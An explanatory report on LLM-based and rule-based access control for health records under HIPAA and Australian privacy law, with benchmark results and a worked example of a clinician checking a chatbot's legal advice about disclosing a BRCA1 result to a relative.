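Attribute-based access control (ABAC), which GPT-Onto-CAABAC was meant to improve on, works by fixed rules. Dhakar, Sinha and Sural (2026), in *Privacy as Permissible Operations*, give a very small example:

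> Permit if designation = doctor and type = medical record. Otherwise deny.

The software looks up the requester's job and the type of document. It grants a doctor's request for a chart and refuses a receptionist's, and the same request always gets the same answer.

But this rule also lets a dermatologist read a neighbour's psychiatric file. The hospital could add a third condition, that it has assigned the doctor to the patient. The software would then refuse an emergency doctor who is treating an unconscious stranger, so the hospital would need another rule for emergencies. Somebody would also have to keep the lists of assignments and emergency staff up to date. *LLMAC* (2026), which proposes using an LLM to enforce access decisions, gives ABAC's drawback as the difficulty of managing attributes and policies in large systems.

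### HIPAA as logic

Researchers were writing health privacy law as logic long before large language models. In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) expressed the theory of contextual integrity as logical formulas about whose information someone sends, how they send it, and what must happen before or afterwards. They formalised only five HIPAA clauses.

Lam, Mitchell and Sundaram wrote part of the Privacy Rule in Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules, and tried it in a prototype hospital messaging portal (*A Formalization of HIPAA for a Medical Messaging System*, 2009). *A prolog based HIPAA online compliance auditor* (Ho and Sundaram, 2008) describes how an earlier version worked. Each message had seven fields: sender, recipient, subject, type of information, purpose, the request it answered, and who had consented. One overall rule checked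 a message by calling the rules for each subsection, which called further rules until they reached recorded facts.

Ho and Sundaram also ran every combination of field values through the program. It allowed many messages they had not expected, which they traced to a broad clause that lets a covered entity use or disclose information for its own operations. Nobody could check an LLM this thoroughly, because users can word a request in endless ways.

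DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, went much further and formalised 84 HIPAA clauses on transmitting information. Some clauses mean that a disclosure may happen *if* a condition holds, and others that it may happen *only if* a condition holds. A disclosure is lawful if it satisfies at least one of the first kind (P) and all of the second kind (N):

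> lawful = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

Suppose the psychologist with the locked notebook wants to send her analysis to the patient's new therapist. Section 164.506(c)(2) permits disclosures for treatment, so one P is true. But section 164.508(a)(2) requires the patient's authorisation for psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions, such as use by the author of the notes for treatment. That exception doesn't cover the new therapist, who didn't write the notes, so without authorisation one N is false and the disclosure is unlawful. Someone who stopped at the first permission would wrongly conclude that the disclosure is lawful, but a program that applies the whole formula would also check the authorisation requirement.

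Other clauses depend on facts that software can't look up. Section 164.512(f)(4) permits a covered entity to tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects the death resulted from a crime. The formula for this clause has six conditions, including that the patient has died and that the recipient is a law enforcement official. A person has to fill in the sixth, which is called "believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime".

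DeYoung and colleagues estimated that software could enforce 17 of the 84 clauses with no human effort per disclosure. Another 30 would need at most a quick check by a trained non-expert. The remaining 37 would need more work, often from a doctor or lawyer. In a companion report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (2010), DeYoung, Garg and colleagues explain that they left out some provisions because these do not regulate specific disclosures.

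Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, found a good way to handle the gaps. Their program marks each condition as true, false or unknown, then returns a shorter rule containing only the unknown conditions. In one of their examples, a hospital may send a patient's information to her doctor for treatment, or to anyone if she has already consented. If the log shows that the recipient is her doctor but records no consent, the only remaining question is whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. A reviewer can answer that without rereading the regulation. Garg and colleagues designed the program mainly for audits after the fact.

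Formulas go out of date, as model training data does. Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program* implements the regulation as amended through February 2006. Any program that contains the 30-day limit for answering patients will need correcting when HHS's new limit becomes mandatory, but a programmer only has to change one number, and the program will use it in every later decision.

### Checking the policy itself

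Access-control software normally enforces an organisation's own policy, which may break the law. Dhakar and colleagues built APLiance, an attribute-based access control (ABAC) framework, to check whether a policy is lawful. They wrote its rules by hand from the first seven sections of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. GPT-5.4-mini reads a website's privacy policy and fills in attributes, such as whether users give informed consent. Software then applies the rules. If an attribute is unknown, the software tries every possible value and accepts the policy only if the result is lawful for all of them.

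The model filled in 94.5% of 400 attributes correctly, but only 64% of those recording whether consent was "unambiguous". The published figures imply that seven of the 25 policies met this requirement and that the model identified one of them. Answering "no" every time would have scored 72%. The model scored 52% when asked directly, without the list of attributes, so breaking up the question seems to have helped. But if the model gets an attribute wrong, the rules will produce a wrong verdict.

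APLiance has not been tried on HIPAA or on requests for individual health records. A hospital could use the same approach to compare its access policy with the law before any software enforces that policy.

### When the model decides

The main attraction of letting a model decide is that it can consider circumstances nobody foresaw when writing the rules and explain its answer in plain language. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) explores a cautious version for smartphone apps, in which users describe their privacy preferences and the system can refer uncertain cases back to them. Referring cases back makes sense on a phone, where the user's own wishes are the standard, but in a hospital the person making the request usually has no authority to decide uncertain cases.

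Thornton and colleagues used this design in their test on the 214 HIPAA flows in PrivaCI-Bench. Each model judged each flow only once, so the test does not measure how often a model's answers would change if it judged the same flow again.

GPT-5.4-mini, the most accurate model, got 188 of the 214 flows right (87.8%) but permitted 11 of the 20 forbidden disclosures. A system that permitted all 20 but got every other flow right would score higher, with 194 correct (90.7%).

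Twenty cases are also too few to measure the miss rate precisely. Eleven out of 20 is 55%, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 34% to 74%. Even this range assumes that the cases are a random sample of forbidden disclosures, which court cases are not. The data also contain a small discrepancy, since Li and colleagues list 19 forbidden flows rather than 20 in their description of PrivaCI-Bench, and their three categories add up to 211.

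Thornton and colleagues don't report how many forbidden flows the other configurations permitted, so a configuration with a lower overall score may have caught more of them.

A hospital that lets a commercial model decide also depends on the company not changing it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same construction insurance questions in March and April 2026. Its score rose from 96.6% to 100%, although the model's name and version had not changed. The next change might lower the score, and a hospital that had tested the March model would have no warning. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is developing a rule-based alternative, so they have an interest in this argument.

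### A gate in front of the model

Thornton and colleagues' own system, Privacy Conductor, takes the decision away from the model. A program called the gate sits between the assistant and the documents. Each document has a label with a sensitivity level and a list of roles that may receive it, such as doctor or billing specialist. The gate releases a document only if the request passes four checks:

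1. The requester has an active role.
2. That role is valid in the setting where they are using it. A doctor doing administrative work, for example, cannot use the doctor role.
3. The document's recipient list includes the role.
4. If the document is about a particular person and its sensitivity level requires an assignment, the requester has an assignment to that person.

The gate doesn't use the wording of the request, so nobody can get a record by phrasing a question cleverly. It also grants or blocks access before the assistant receives the document, so the assistant can't reveal a record it wasn't given.

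To test the gate, the researchers invented a clinic with 105 documents, ranging from lab reports to salary letters. Its 24 users were ten patients, eight doctors or nurses, and six staff in billing, HR or IT. Every user requested every document, which made 2,520 requests. The gate allowed 259 and refused 2,261, matching the labels that people had written for every request.

This perfect score shows only that the researchers programmed the gate correctly, because the labels it followed also defined the right answers. It is more interesting to see what happens when a model writes the labels.

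### When the model writes the labels

Thornton and colleagues had six models label the documents, testing Claude Opus 4.8 both with and without extended thinking, for seven configurations. The models were given each document's title, type, subject and full text, along with general guidance, such as to send financial records to billing staff and restrict mental health records to doctors. Each configuration labelled all 105 documents five times with identical instructions, and the gate applied the labels.

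In the table, the last column compares all five runs, and the others describe the first run.

| Configuration | Sensitivity level correct | Recipient list correct | Wrongful disclosures | Wrongful refusals | Decisions that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
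| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

The models were much better at describing a document than at choosing who should receive it. They got the sensitivity level right for 78% to 86% of documents, but the recipient list for only 23% to 80%. The gap is understandable, because a blood test is clearly a clinical record, but nothing in it shows whether a particular clinic lets nurses open it. When the researchers restored the human labels one field at a time, they traced every wrongful disclosure to the recipient list.

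The clinic's policy permits far fewer requests than it forbids, so similar counts of wrongful refusals and wrongful disclosures represent very different error rates. Sonnet 5's 64 wrongful disclosures are 2.8% of the requests it should have refused, while GPT-5.4's 100 wrongful refusals are 39% of those it should have granted. A clinic that chose GPT-5.4 because it disclosed the least would turn down more than a third of legitimate requests.

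The fourth check relied on assignments written by people, which hid some of the models' mistakes. If a model wrongly added "nurse" to a recipient list, the gate still refused any nurse without an assignment to that patient. GPT-5.4 wrongly added roles more often than it left them out, yet caused only nine wrongful disclosures.

Repeating the labelling changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions. Opus 4.8 caused 34 wrongful disclosures in its best run and 57 in its worst. A clinic could stop access from changing day to day by labelling its documents once and keeping the result, but its policy would then depend on which run it kept.

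GPT-5.4-nano had the fewest unstable decisions but was not the safest configuration. Nine of its 13 unstable decisions involved records that the requester should not have received, compared with none of GPT-5.4's 40. The results are not a fair comparison of the two companies, because the Claude models used their default randomness settings while the OpenAI models ran at temperature zero where possible.

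Taking a majority vote of the five runs hardly helped. With voting, Opus 4.8 made 33 wrongful disclosures, one fewer than in its best run. Sonnet 5 made 66, more than in any single run (46 to 64). One likely explanation is that each run correctly labeled a few documents that the model usually got wrong, and the vote overrode those labels.

Larger models and extended thinking did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.4 matched far fewer recipient lists than its two smaller versions, and Opus 4.8 matched slightly more with extended thinking off than on.

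### How much the labelling test can show

The researchers used one annotator's labels as the correct answers and did not ask anyone else to label the documents. Another clinic manager might have chosen different recipient lists, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. An experienced records officer with the same instructions might also have missed many of the lists.

The records were synthetic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote their contents. The 2,520 requests involve only 105 documents, so one bad label can produce several wrong decisions.

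More importantly, the recipient lists reflected local policy that no model could infer from the documents. HIPAA does not specify which nurse in a clinic may open a particular chart. The experiment therefore shows that models are bad at guessing a policy from partial information. They might do much better with the clinic's complete policy. The instability is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on whose labels were correct.

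The study tested no Google models and none of the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, some of which came out after the study. These models might classify documents better and catch more of the forbidden HIPAA disclosures, but they would still have no access to decisions the clinic never wrote down.

Thornton and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a compromise in which a model drafts the descriptive labels, an accountable person checks the recipient lists, and the gate enforces the result.

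### When the model writes the rules

A model can also draft the rules. This saves more work than labelling, but a mistake in one rule can affect thousands of records. For example, if a policy lets patients read "their own records" and the model leaves out "their own", the rule will let every patient read everyone's records.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a safeguard against this error. Ordinary software searches the original policy for phrases such as "their own records". If the drafted rule has no matching condition, the software sends it back to the model for correction.

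Another safeguard is to ask a model whether the original sentence states the drafted rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a test with 120 rules that researchers deliberately made too broad, for example by having a rule cover a whole patient record when the sentence named something narrower. The check caught 109 of them and flagged only 2.3% of comparable correct rules. Mistakes that a model makes by itself may be harder to spot.

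A rule can also be valid code and still mean the wrong thing. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write access rules for 228 real software projects, using each project's code and documentation. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the rule sets passed the official checking tools. The researchers then had different LLMs write sample requests and the expected answer to each. Rules in one programming language gave the expected answer at least 98% of the time, but rules in another did so only 76% to 80%of the time. Some of the expected answers were also wrong, though reviewers confirmed more than 90% of a sample.

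Human drafting is also an imperfect standard, since between 41% and 56% of the rule sets that the projects' own developers wrote failed the official checks.

There is some evidence that having LLMs draft rules works better than having them decide cases directly. In Simpson and colleagues' system, LLMs write rules from legal texts and software applies them. On 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks, the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models answering directly. Its answers also matched its own rules in all 225 of the researchers' scenarios, but any working rule-based program should do this.

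### A wrong rule, applied perfectly

Software that follows fixed rules applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) has an LLM draft access rules and a human expert verify them. In its HIPAA example, a doctor may read a patient's record only if she is that patient's designated physician. A hospital could reasonably adopt this policy, but HIPAA's permission for treatment is not limited to a designated physician. Software that enforced the rule as a HIPAA requirement would always deny access to a doctor covering the night shift. An expert who checked only whether the code matched the rule as written would miss the error.

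Privacy Conductor's test policy has a similar problem. It restricts ten particularly sensitive documents, including five mental health assessments, to doctors. If a patient asked for her own assessment, the gate would refuse, although HIPAA generally gives patients access to such records. The test would count that refusal as correct, so the gate's perfect score doesn't reveal the problem. This may not matter if patients can get their records another way.

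The gate also has no exception for emergencies and can't release part of a document. It doesn't check why an assigned doctor wants a record, so it would handle a request made for treatment the same way as one made on behalf of the patient's employer.

Fixed rules cannot settle vague terms. The Brisbane GP's clinic could write the threat exception as an ABAC rule that permits a warning if the threat is serious, the disclosure is necessary to lessen it, and getting the patient's consent is impracticable. The software would apply this rule the same way every time, but someone would first have to enter whether the threat was serious.

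The clinic could try to avoid that judgment by defining a serious threat as one that mentions a weapon. The answers would then be consistent, but the software would bar the GP from warning a man whose brother had threatened to strangle him. A program like Garg and colleagues' would be more useful to her. It could confirm the conditions that the clinic's records settle and leave her to judge how dangerous her patient is.

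## Checking an answer before records are released

In *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*, Tiller and Otlowski (2025) use two fictional sisters, Cassie and Molly, to explain how a clinician could contact a patient's relative. Cassie carries a variant of the BRCA1 gene that greatly increases her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Molly has a 50% chance of carrying it too, and doesn't know this. Their clinician, Dr Netix, could write to Molly with Cassie's consent. The case is harder if Cassie refuses. Suppose she does, and Dr Netix, who works in Victoria, asks a chatbot whether he may tell Molly anyway.

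If he writes when the law forbids it, he breaks Cassie's confidence and can't undo it. If he wrongly believes he must stay silent, Molly may not learn of the risk until she has cancer. He can check the chatbot's answer in nine steps.

| Step | Failure it catches | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the patient's identity out of unapproved tools | Disclosing a record while asking about it | Privacy law and a documented breach |
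| 2. Write down the facts and the unknowns | An answer that assumes a missing fact | Experiments with incomplete descriptions |
| 3. Confirm the governing law | A good analysis of the wrong law | Experiments on assumed jurisdictions |
| 4. Open the current official text | Cancelled, amended or future rules | Documented examples |
| 5. Match each legal claim to its clause | Invented citations, and real ones that don't support the claim | Studies of citation errors |
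| 6. Look for exceptions and stricter laws | A rule applied without its limits | Single examples and professional judgment |
| 7. Argue the opposite result | A one-sided answer accepted too quickly | Experiments on other tasks |
| 8. Send vague or high-stakes questions to a qualified person | False certainty | Tests of unstable answers; whom to ask is professional judgment |
| 9. Record the reasons | A decision that nobody can explain or correct | Legal requirements and professional judgment |

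Nobody appears to have tested these steps together on health-records requests. For most of the steps, there is evidence that the errors they are meant to catch occur, but not of how often the steps catch them.

### Keeping the patient out of the prompt

Dr Netix can ask his question without identifying anyone. He could write that a private specialist in Victoria has an adult patient with an inherited variant that sharply raises her cancer risk, and that she refuses to let him tell her sister. Cassie's name, birth date and suburb would not change the legal answer. Removing a name isn't always enough, though, because a very rare disease in a small town can identify a family.

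In October 2024, the OAIC advised organisations not to enter personal information, particularly sensitive information, into publicly available generative AI tools. According to Casley's *Other Victorian privacy legislation* (2022), Victorian law also allows an organisation to send health information out of the state only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's consent or where similar safeguards apply at the destination. A clinician who pastes a file into a chatbot often doesn't know where the company's servers are.

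In September 2024 the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy in the state's public sector, published an investigation of a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The report was about a child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The regulator found that the worker had entered personal information into ChatGPT, sending it to an overseas company and out of the control of the worker's department.

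The report also played down the risk to the child. It cited a doll as evidence that the parents had provided age-appropriate toys, when the child's father had allegedly used the doll for sexual purposes. The regulator concluded that this had not changed the court's decision or the department's. It found breaches of two privacy principles, one on the accuracy of information and one on its security, and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools.

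Nearly 900 of the department's staff, about 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. They may not all have entered personal information, but this suggests that a department can't rely on staff to work out the rules themselves.

An organisation that approves a tool should have a contract that covers who can read the prompts, where the supplier stores them, how long it keeps them and whether it trains models on them. Deleting a chat does not guarantee that the supplier will erase it. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new chats until that September.

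Even an approved tool should get only the information needed to answer the question. Glenn Cohen made a similar point to Harvard Law Today about referrals. A doctor who sends a patient with a breast mass to a surgeon includes the scans and the relevant history but leaves out a psychiatric record from ten years ago.

### What Dr Netix needs to find out

Models rarely identify missing details unless prompted to, so Dr Netix should list the facts himself before he asks. The conditions in the law determine which facts he needs, so he may have to return to the list after reading the statute.

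- Does he work for a private practice, a private hospital or a public hospital?
- Did his employer get the result while providing Cassie with a health service, and on or after 21 December 2001?
- Is Cassie alive?
- Is Molly related to her by blood, or is she a stepsister?
- Has anyone properly discussed the refusal with Cassie?
- Is the test result reliable?
- Could Molly do anything useful with the information?

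He should write "unknown" where he doesn't know, because a blank is easy to overlook. The question about reliability is legal as well as medical, because the OAIC (2025) expects providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that genetic information is accurate before they disclose it. In its example, a patient brings in a home test that suggests haemochromatosis, an inherited condition, and doesn't want his siblings told. The OAIC says that having a proper laboratory repeat the test might be a reasonable step before anyone contacts the siblings.

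### One doctor, two sets of rules

The answer to the first question determines which statutes apply.

| Dr Netix's employer | Statutes he needs to check |
|---|---|
| Private practice | Federal Privacy Act and Victoria's Health Records Act |
| Private hospital | Both of those, and section 141 of Victoria's Health Services Act |
| Victorian public hospital | Health Records Act and section 141, but generally not the Privacy Act |

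According to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), section 141 prohibits hospitals, day procedure centres and community health centres from disclosing information that could identify a patient unless an exception applies. The handbook lists a maximum fine of $9,616 for a breach.

The division is awkward for doctors who work in both the public and private sectors. Otlowski (2015), in *Disclosing genetic information to at-risk relatives*, cites 2012 figures that put their number at 16,497 of about 78,000 employed doctors. If Dr Netix sees Cassie at his private rooms on Monday and at a public hospital on Tuesday, a question that mentions only "a doctor in Victoria" omits the sector, which determines which law applies. Some state-owned companies also count as private organisations under the Privacy Act, so the provider's name may not be enough to tell which law applies.

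For private providers, the main provision is section 16B(4) of the Privacy Act. It permits disclosure of genetic information without the patient's consent on four conditions:

1. The provider collected the information while providing the patient with a health service.
2. It reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to a genetic relative's life, health or safety.
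3. It follows guidelines made under section 95AA of the Act.
4. It discloses the information to that relative.

The nine guidelines are in *Use and disclosure of genetic information to a patient’s genetic relatives* (2024), by the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the federal medical research agency. A clinician who relies on section 16B(4) has to follow all of them.

### Whether the word "imminent" is still there

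A public hospital must rely on Victoria's own exception for threats, Health Privacy Principle 2.2(h). The secondary sources describe it inconsistently. In 2015 Otlowski wrote that a threat had to be both serious and imminent. MDA National (2017), a medical indemnity insurer, reported that a coroner had recommended considering whether to remove "imminent". Casley's 2022 summary gives "serious or imminent" as an example. Fitzroy Legal Service mentions only a serious threat.

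Whether the law requires a threat to be "imminent" could decide the case. Molly's cancer might be 20 years away, so that requirement would almost certainly prevent a public hospital from writing to her. A test that requires only a serious threat might allow the letter, because a serious threat need not be close in time. A chatbot that has learned from all four sources might give any of these versions, and asking it again wouldn't show which one is current.

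Dr Netix should therefore open the Act on the state's official website and check the version number as well as the title. Victorian Legislation labels its page for version 024 of the *Health Records Act 2001* "Act in force", although AMA Victoria (2024), the state's medical association, was already linking to version 049 in March 2024. The label refers to the Act as a whole, but the wording of version 024 is out of date.

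The federal guidelines have the same problem on a smaller scale. Tiller and Otlowski's 2025 article cites the 2014 edition, which the 2024 edition replaced. The NHMRC kept the substance nearly the same, so the old edition would probably not have led Dr Netix to a different answer, but he would have to compare the two to know that. The NHMRC expects to revise the guidelines substantially once the government finishes its reforms of the Privacy Act.

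### Matching claims to clauses

The next step is to copy each legal claim out of the chatbot's answer, find the clause that is supposed to support it, and read both. All four claims in the table could easily come from a real document about genetic privacy.

| Claim | What the law or guidance provides |
|---|---|
| The OAIC's 2025 update allows doctors to contact relatives without consent | The update clarified cases in which the patient consents. The permission to act without consent was already in the Act |
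| The genetic exception is in Privacy Principle 6.2(c) | Paragraph (c) covers general threats under section 16A. The genetic exception comes under paragraph (d) and section 16B(4) |
| The section 95AA guidelines do not have the force of law | The OAIC describes them as legally binding |
| Dr Netix must warn Molly | Section 16B(4) permits disclosure and creates no duty to disclose |

The claim about the 2025 update is an easy mistake to make. Monash University's *Privacy regulator confirms clinicians can notify patients’ relatives of genetic risk* explains in its text that the patient has to consent, but the first of its "key points" omits that condition. Fitzroy Legal Service itself cites paragraph 6.2(c) for the genetic exception, and Otlowski wrote in 2015 that the guidelines lacked the force of law. A chatbot could therefore repeat an error from a respectable source.

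Relying on the wrong paragraph could also lead to the wrong decision. The OAIC says anyone who discloses genetic information without consent must follow the section 95AA guidelines, but section 16A, the general exception for threats, doesn't mention them. If Dr Netix relied on section 16A alone, he might write to Molly without discussing the case with colleagues or properly trying to get Cassie's consent. Section 16A also requires that obtaining consent be unreasonable or impracticable, which is at least doubtful when a patient has been asked and has refused.

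### Exceptions, addresses and confidentiality

Other provisions may limit a permission to disclose, so the search should continue after one is found. Section 16B(4) does not cover threats to an unborn child. If Molly were pregnant, Dr Netix could rely on the risk to Molly but not on a risk to the baby. The guidelines also generally allow disclosure only to third-degree relatives, such as first cousins, or closer. To reach more distant relatives, the clinician can ask any notified relative who gets in touch for consent to contact that person's own relatives.

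He also needs Molly's address. If the clinic has it because Cassie named her as next of kin, the clinic collected it for another purpose. According to the OAIC, he can still use it if asking Molly first is unreasonable or impracticable and he reasonably believes that contacting her is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to her life or health. He can also collect the address from Cassie or from public records on similar grounds.

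The reasoning behind this has changed. Tiller and colleagues argued in 2023 that contact details were not sensitive information, so a clinic didn't need the relative's consent to collect them. The OAIC's 2025 guidance treats them as health information in this situation and relies on the exception for serious threats instead. Both approaches allow the clinic to collect Molly's address. If the condition were mild, the clinic might be able to collect it under the older reasoning but not under the OAIC's.

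In the letter, Dr Netix should tell Molly only what she needs to know about the increased risk, and should avoid identifying Cassie or revealing that she refused. The NHMRC also advises against naming the condition in the information sent to relatives. A chatbot asked for a clear and friendly letter could easily name the BRCA1 gene and mention Molly's sister, so he has to check the draft against the guidelines even if the legal advice was right.

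Finally, Cassie may have a claim outside privacy legislation. Courts recognise a duty of confidentiality between doctor and patient, and the NHMRC warns that it applies in addition to the Privacy Act. A doctor who follows the example scenarios in the guidelines may not be protected from a claim for breaching that duty. A disclosure in the public interest may be lawful, but Fitzroy Legal Service says this area of law is unclear and a court might hold the doctor liable. But the NHMRC sees no valid basis in current law for suggesting that a doctor could be liable for *not* telling a relative.

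In a public hospital, section 141 has an exception for disclosures that Principle 2.2(h) describes. The Health Complaints Commissioner's *Health Privacy in Victoria* (2019) explains that the Health Records Act does not override section 141, so Dr Netix must still comply with that section even if the Act permits the letter. If the current text requires only a serious threat, both statutes probably allow him to tell Molly. The state regulator had not confirmed that reading when Monash University published its statement, even for patients who consent.

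### Arguing that he should not write

By this point Dr Netix probably expects the answer to be yes. He should now try to make the best case for no.

Cassie may have refused in shock on the day she got her result. The guidelines require reasonable steps to obtain her consent, and recommend giving her time to reconsider and arranging genetic counselling, unless the condition is urgent. There may also be a way to protect Molly without disclosing anything. Cassie might agree to give her a letter, or an aunt who already knows might tell her. If so, the disclosure may not be "necessary". The law could well permit disclosure only after these options have been tried.

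Some experimental evidence supports hearing both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two LLMs that had read the story argued for opposite answers, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. People who read these debates answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had no help.

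Unlike these, a legal question may not have one right answer. An LLM can also write a persuasive argument for a bad position when asked. Dr Netix should treat the opposing argument as a list of points to check against the statute, not as a vote.

### Do people catch a model's mistakes?

All of these steps rely on a person noticing errors, and experiments in other fields suggest that people often miss them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

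| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These were specialists doing their ordinary work of reading scans. A receptionist who checks a chatbot's reading of the Health Records Act has much less expertise to rely on.

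A person and a model together may also not outperform either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. The reviewer therefore needs some knowledge or information that the model lacks, such as the current text of the Act or the patient's full story. These results don't mean that a clinic should remove the reviewer, since the law may require that person to make the decision.

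Explanations don't reliably solve the problem, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some designs made participants think first, for example by having them choose before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but they didn't eliminate it, and participants liked them less. Dr Netix could do the same by writing down his own provisional answer before he reads the chatbot's.

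None of these studies involved health-records law, so they can't show what share of legal errors a records officer would miss. They do justify designing the review carefully.

### When a second model helps

Dr Netix can put the same question to another chatbot in a minute. If the answers differ, he knows that something needs checking, but agreement is only limited evidence that they are right, because two models can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For example, both chatbots could give the outdated answer that Victoria requires an imminent threat, because both were trained on the same old articles.

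A second model is more useful when its job is to criticise the first model's answer. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code written by another model. It found more of the errors than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false problems.

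A records office could do the equivalent by giving the second model the official text and one claim from the first model's answer, and asking which words support the claim. A person can check the reply in a few seconds by finding those words in that text. A general instruction to review an answer for compliance is a weaker check, as in the disease-report example, where a small model approved advice to delay a compulsory report.

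### Who should take over, and what to write down

Dr Netix has to decide for himself whether Molly faces a "serious threat", because checking citations won't settle it. The OAIC's test combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A disastrous outcome that is very unlikely would not normally qualify, while a variant that increases the risk of a particular cancer may, even if nobody knows when the cancer would appear. The NHMRC adds that he should consider whether the condition is preventable or treatable, and whether Molly could benefit from knowing. An inherited trait with mild effects would not meet the test, but a 50% chance of a BRCA1 variant, with preventive care available, seems to meet it fairly easily.

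The guidelines require him to discuss the case with other health practitioners who have the right expertise before he decides. Consulting a chatbot doesn't satisfy this requirement because it is not a health practitioner. He should keep Cassie's identity out of his discussions with practitioners too, where practicable.

A geneticist can assess the danger to Molly, but a lawyer should answer the question about confidentiality. The NHMRC suggests that doctors consider consulting their medical defence organisation, which provides legal help to its members, before authorising a disclosure. The Health Complaints Commissioner, which administers Victoria's Health Records Act, invites questions from organisations. It explains the Act but does not give legal advice.

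An office can't send every question to a lawyer, but referral is sensible when a request depends on a vague term, the laws seem to conflict, rewording the question changes the chatbot's answer, or a mistake could seriously harm someone. This list is a matter of judgment, and each office will have to adjust it. Routine requests, such as a patient's request for recent blood test results, shouldn't wait for legal review, because delay can amount to a wrongful refusal.

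The guidelines require Dr Netix to document every stage, including how he decided to disclose without consent. The NHMRC also tells doctors to record a decision *not* to disclose. His note should cover:

- the facts he relied on and those he couldn't establish
- the laws he checked, with version numbers and the date
- the clauses that support the decision
- the best argument against it and his answer to that argument
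- whom he consulted and what they advised
- which chatbot he used, if any, and what he asked it

The note should give his own reasons, because a copy of the chatbot's answer would not show why he believed the disclosure was necessary. When an organisation refuses a patient's request for access, the patient is also entitled to a written explanation under the Health Records Act, according to Casley.

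### Three hundred forbidden requests

An organisation should test a tool before relying on it regularly and, as with the HIPAA cases, score forbidden and permitted requests separately. The wrongful-disclosure rate is the share of *forbidden* requests for which the tool would release records.

A tool that makes no mistakes in a small test may still make them fairly often. Suppose it wrongly releases 1% of forbidden requests. Its chance of getting any one of them right is 0.99, so its chance of getting *n* independent requests right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. With 20 requests, that chance is 82%, so a perfect score would be unsurprising. It falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 299:

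> 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

An organisation needs to test the tool on about 300 forbidden requests, without a single error, to claim with 95% confidence that its error rate on such requests is below 1%. If the tool makes any errors, the test needs more requests.

| Wrongful disclosures in the test | Forbidden requests needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The HIPAA cases that researchers have used so far include only 20 forbidden disclosures. Even a model that caught all 20 could still allow almost 14% of forbidden disclosures, at the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

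To collect 300 forbidden requests, the organisation will have to search its old files and ask health lawyers to write more. If 2% of its requests are forbidden, waiting for 300 to arrive would take about 15,000 requests. The lawyers should settle the correct answers before anyone sees the tool's replies. Some of the request descriptions should omit a decisive fact, so that the only correct response is to ask for it.

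The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent and resemble the ones the office will receive. Three hundred versions of a boss asking for an employee's file would mostly test one rule. The test set should include requests from relatives, police, insurers, lawyers and other clinicians, and should cover both the public and private sectors if the office deals with both. It should stay private, because a model may learn published questions during training. The office should repeat the test when the model, its instructions or the law changes, and at intervals even if nothing seems different, since suppliers can alter a model without renaming it.

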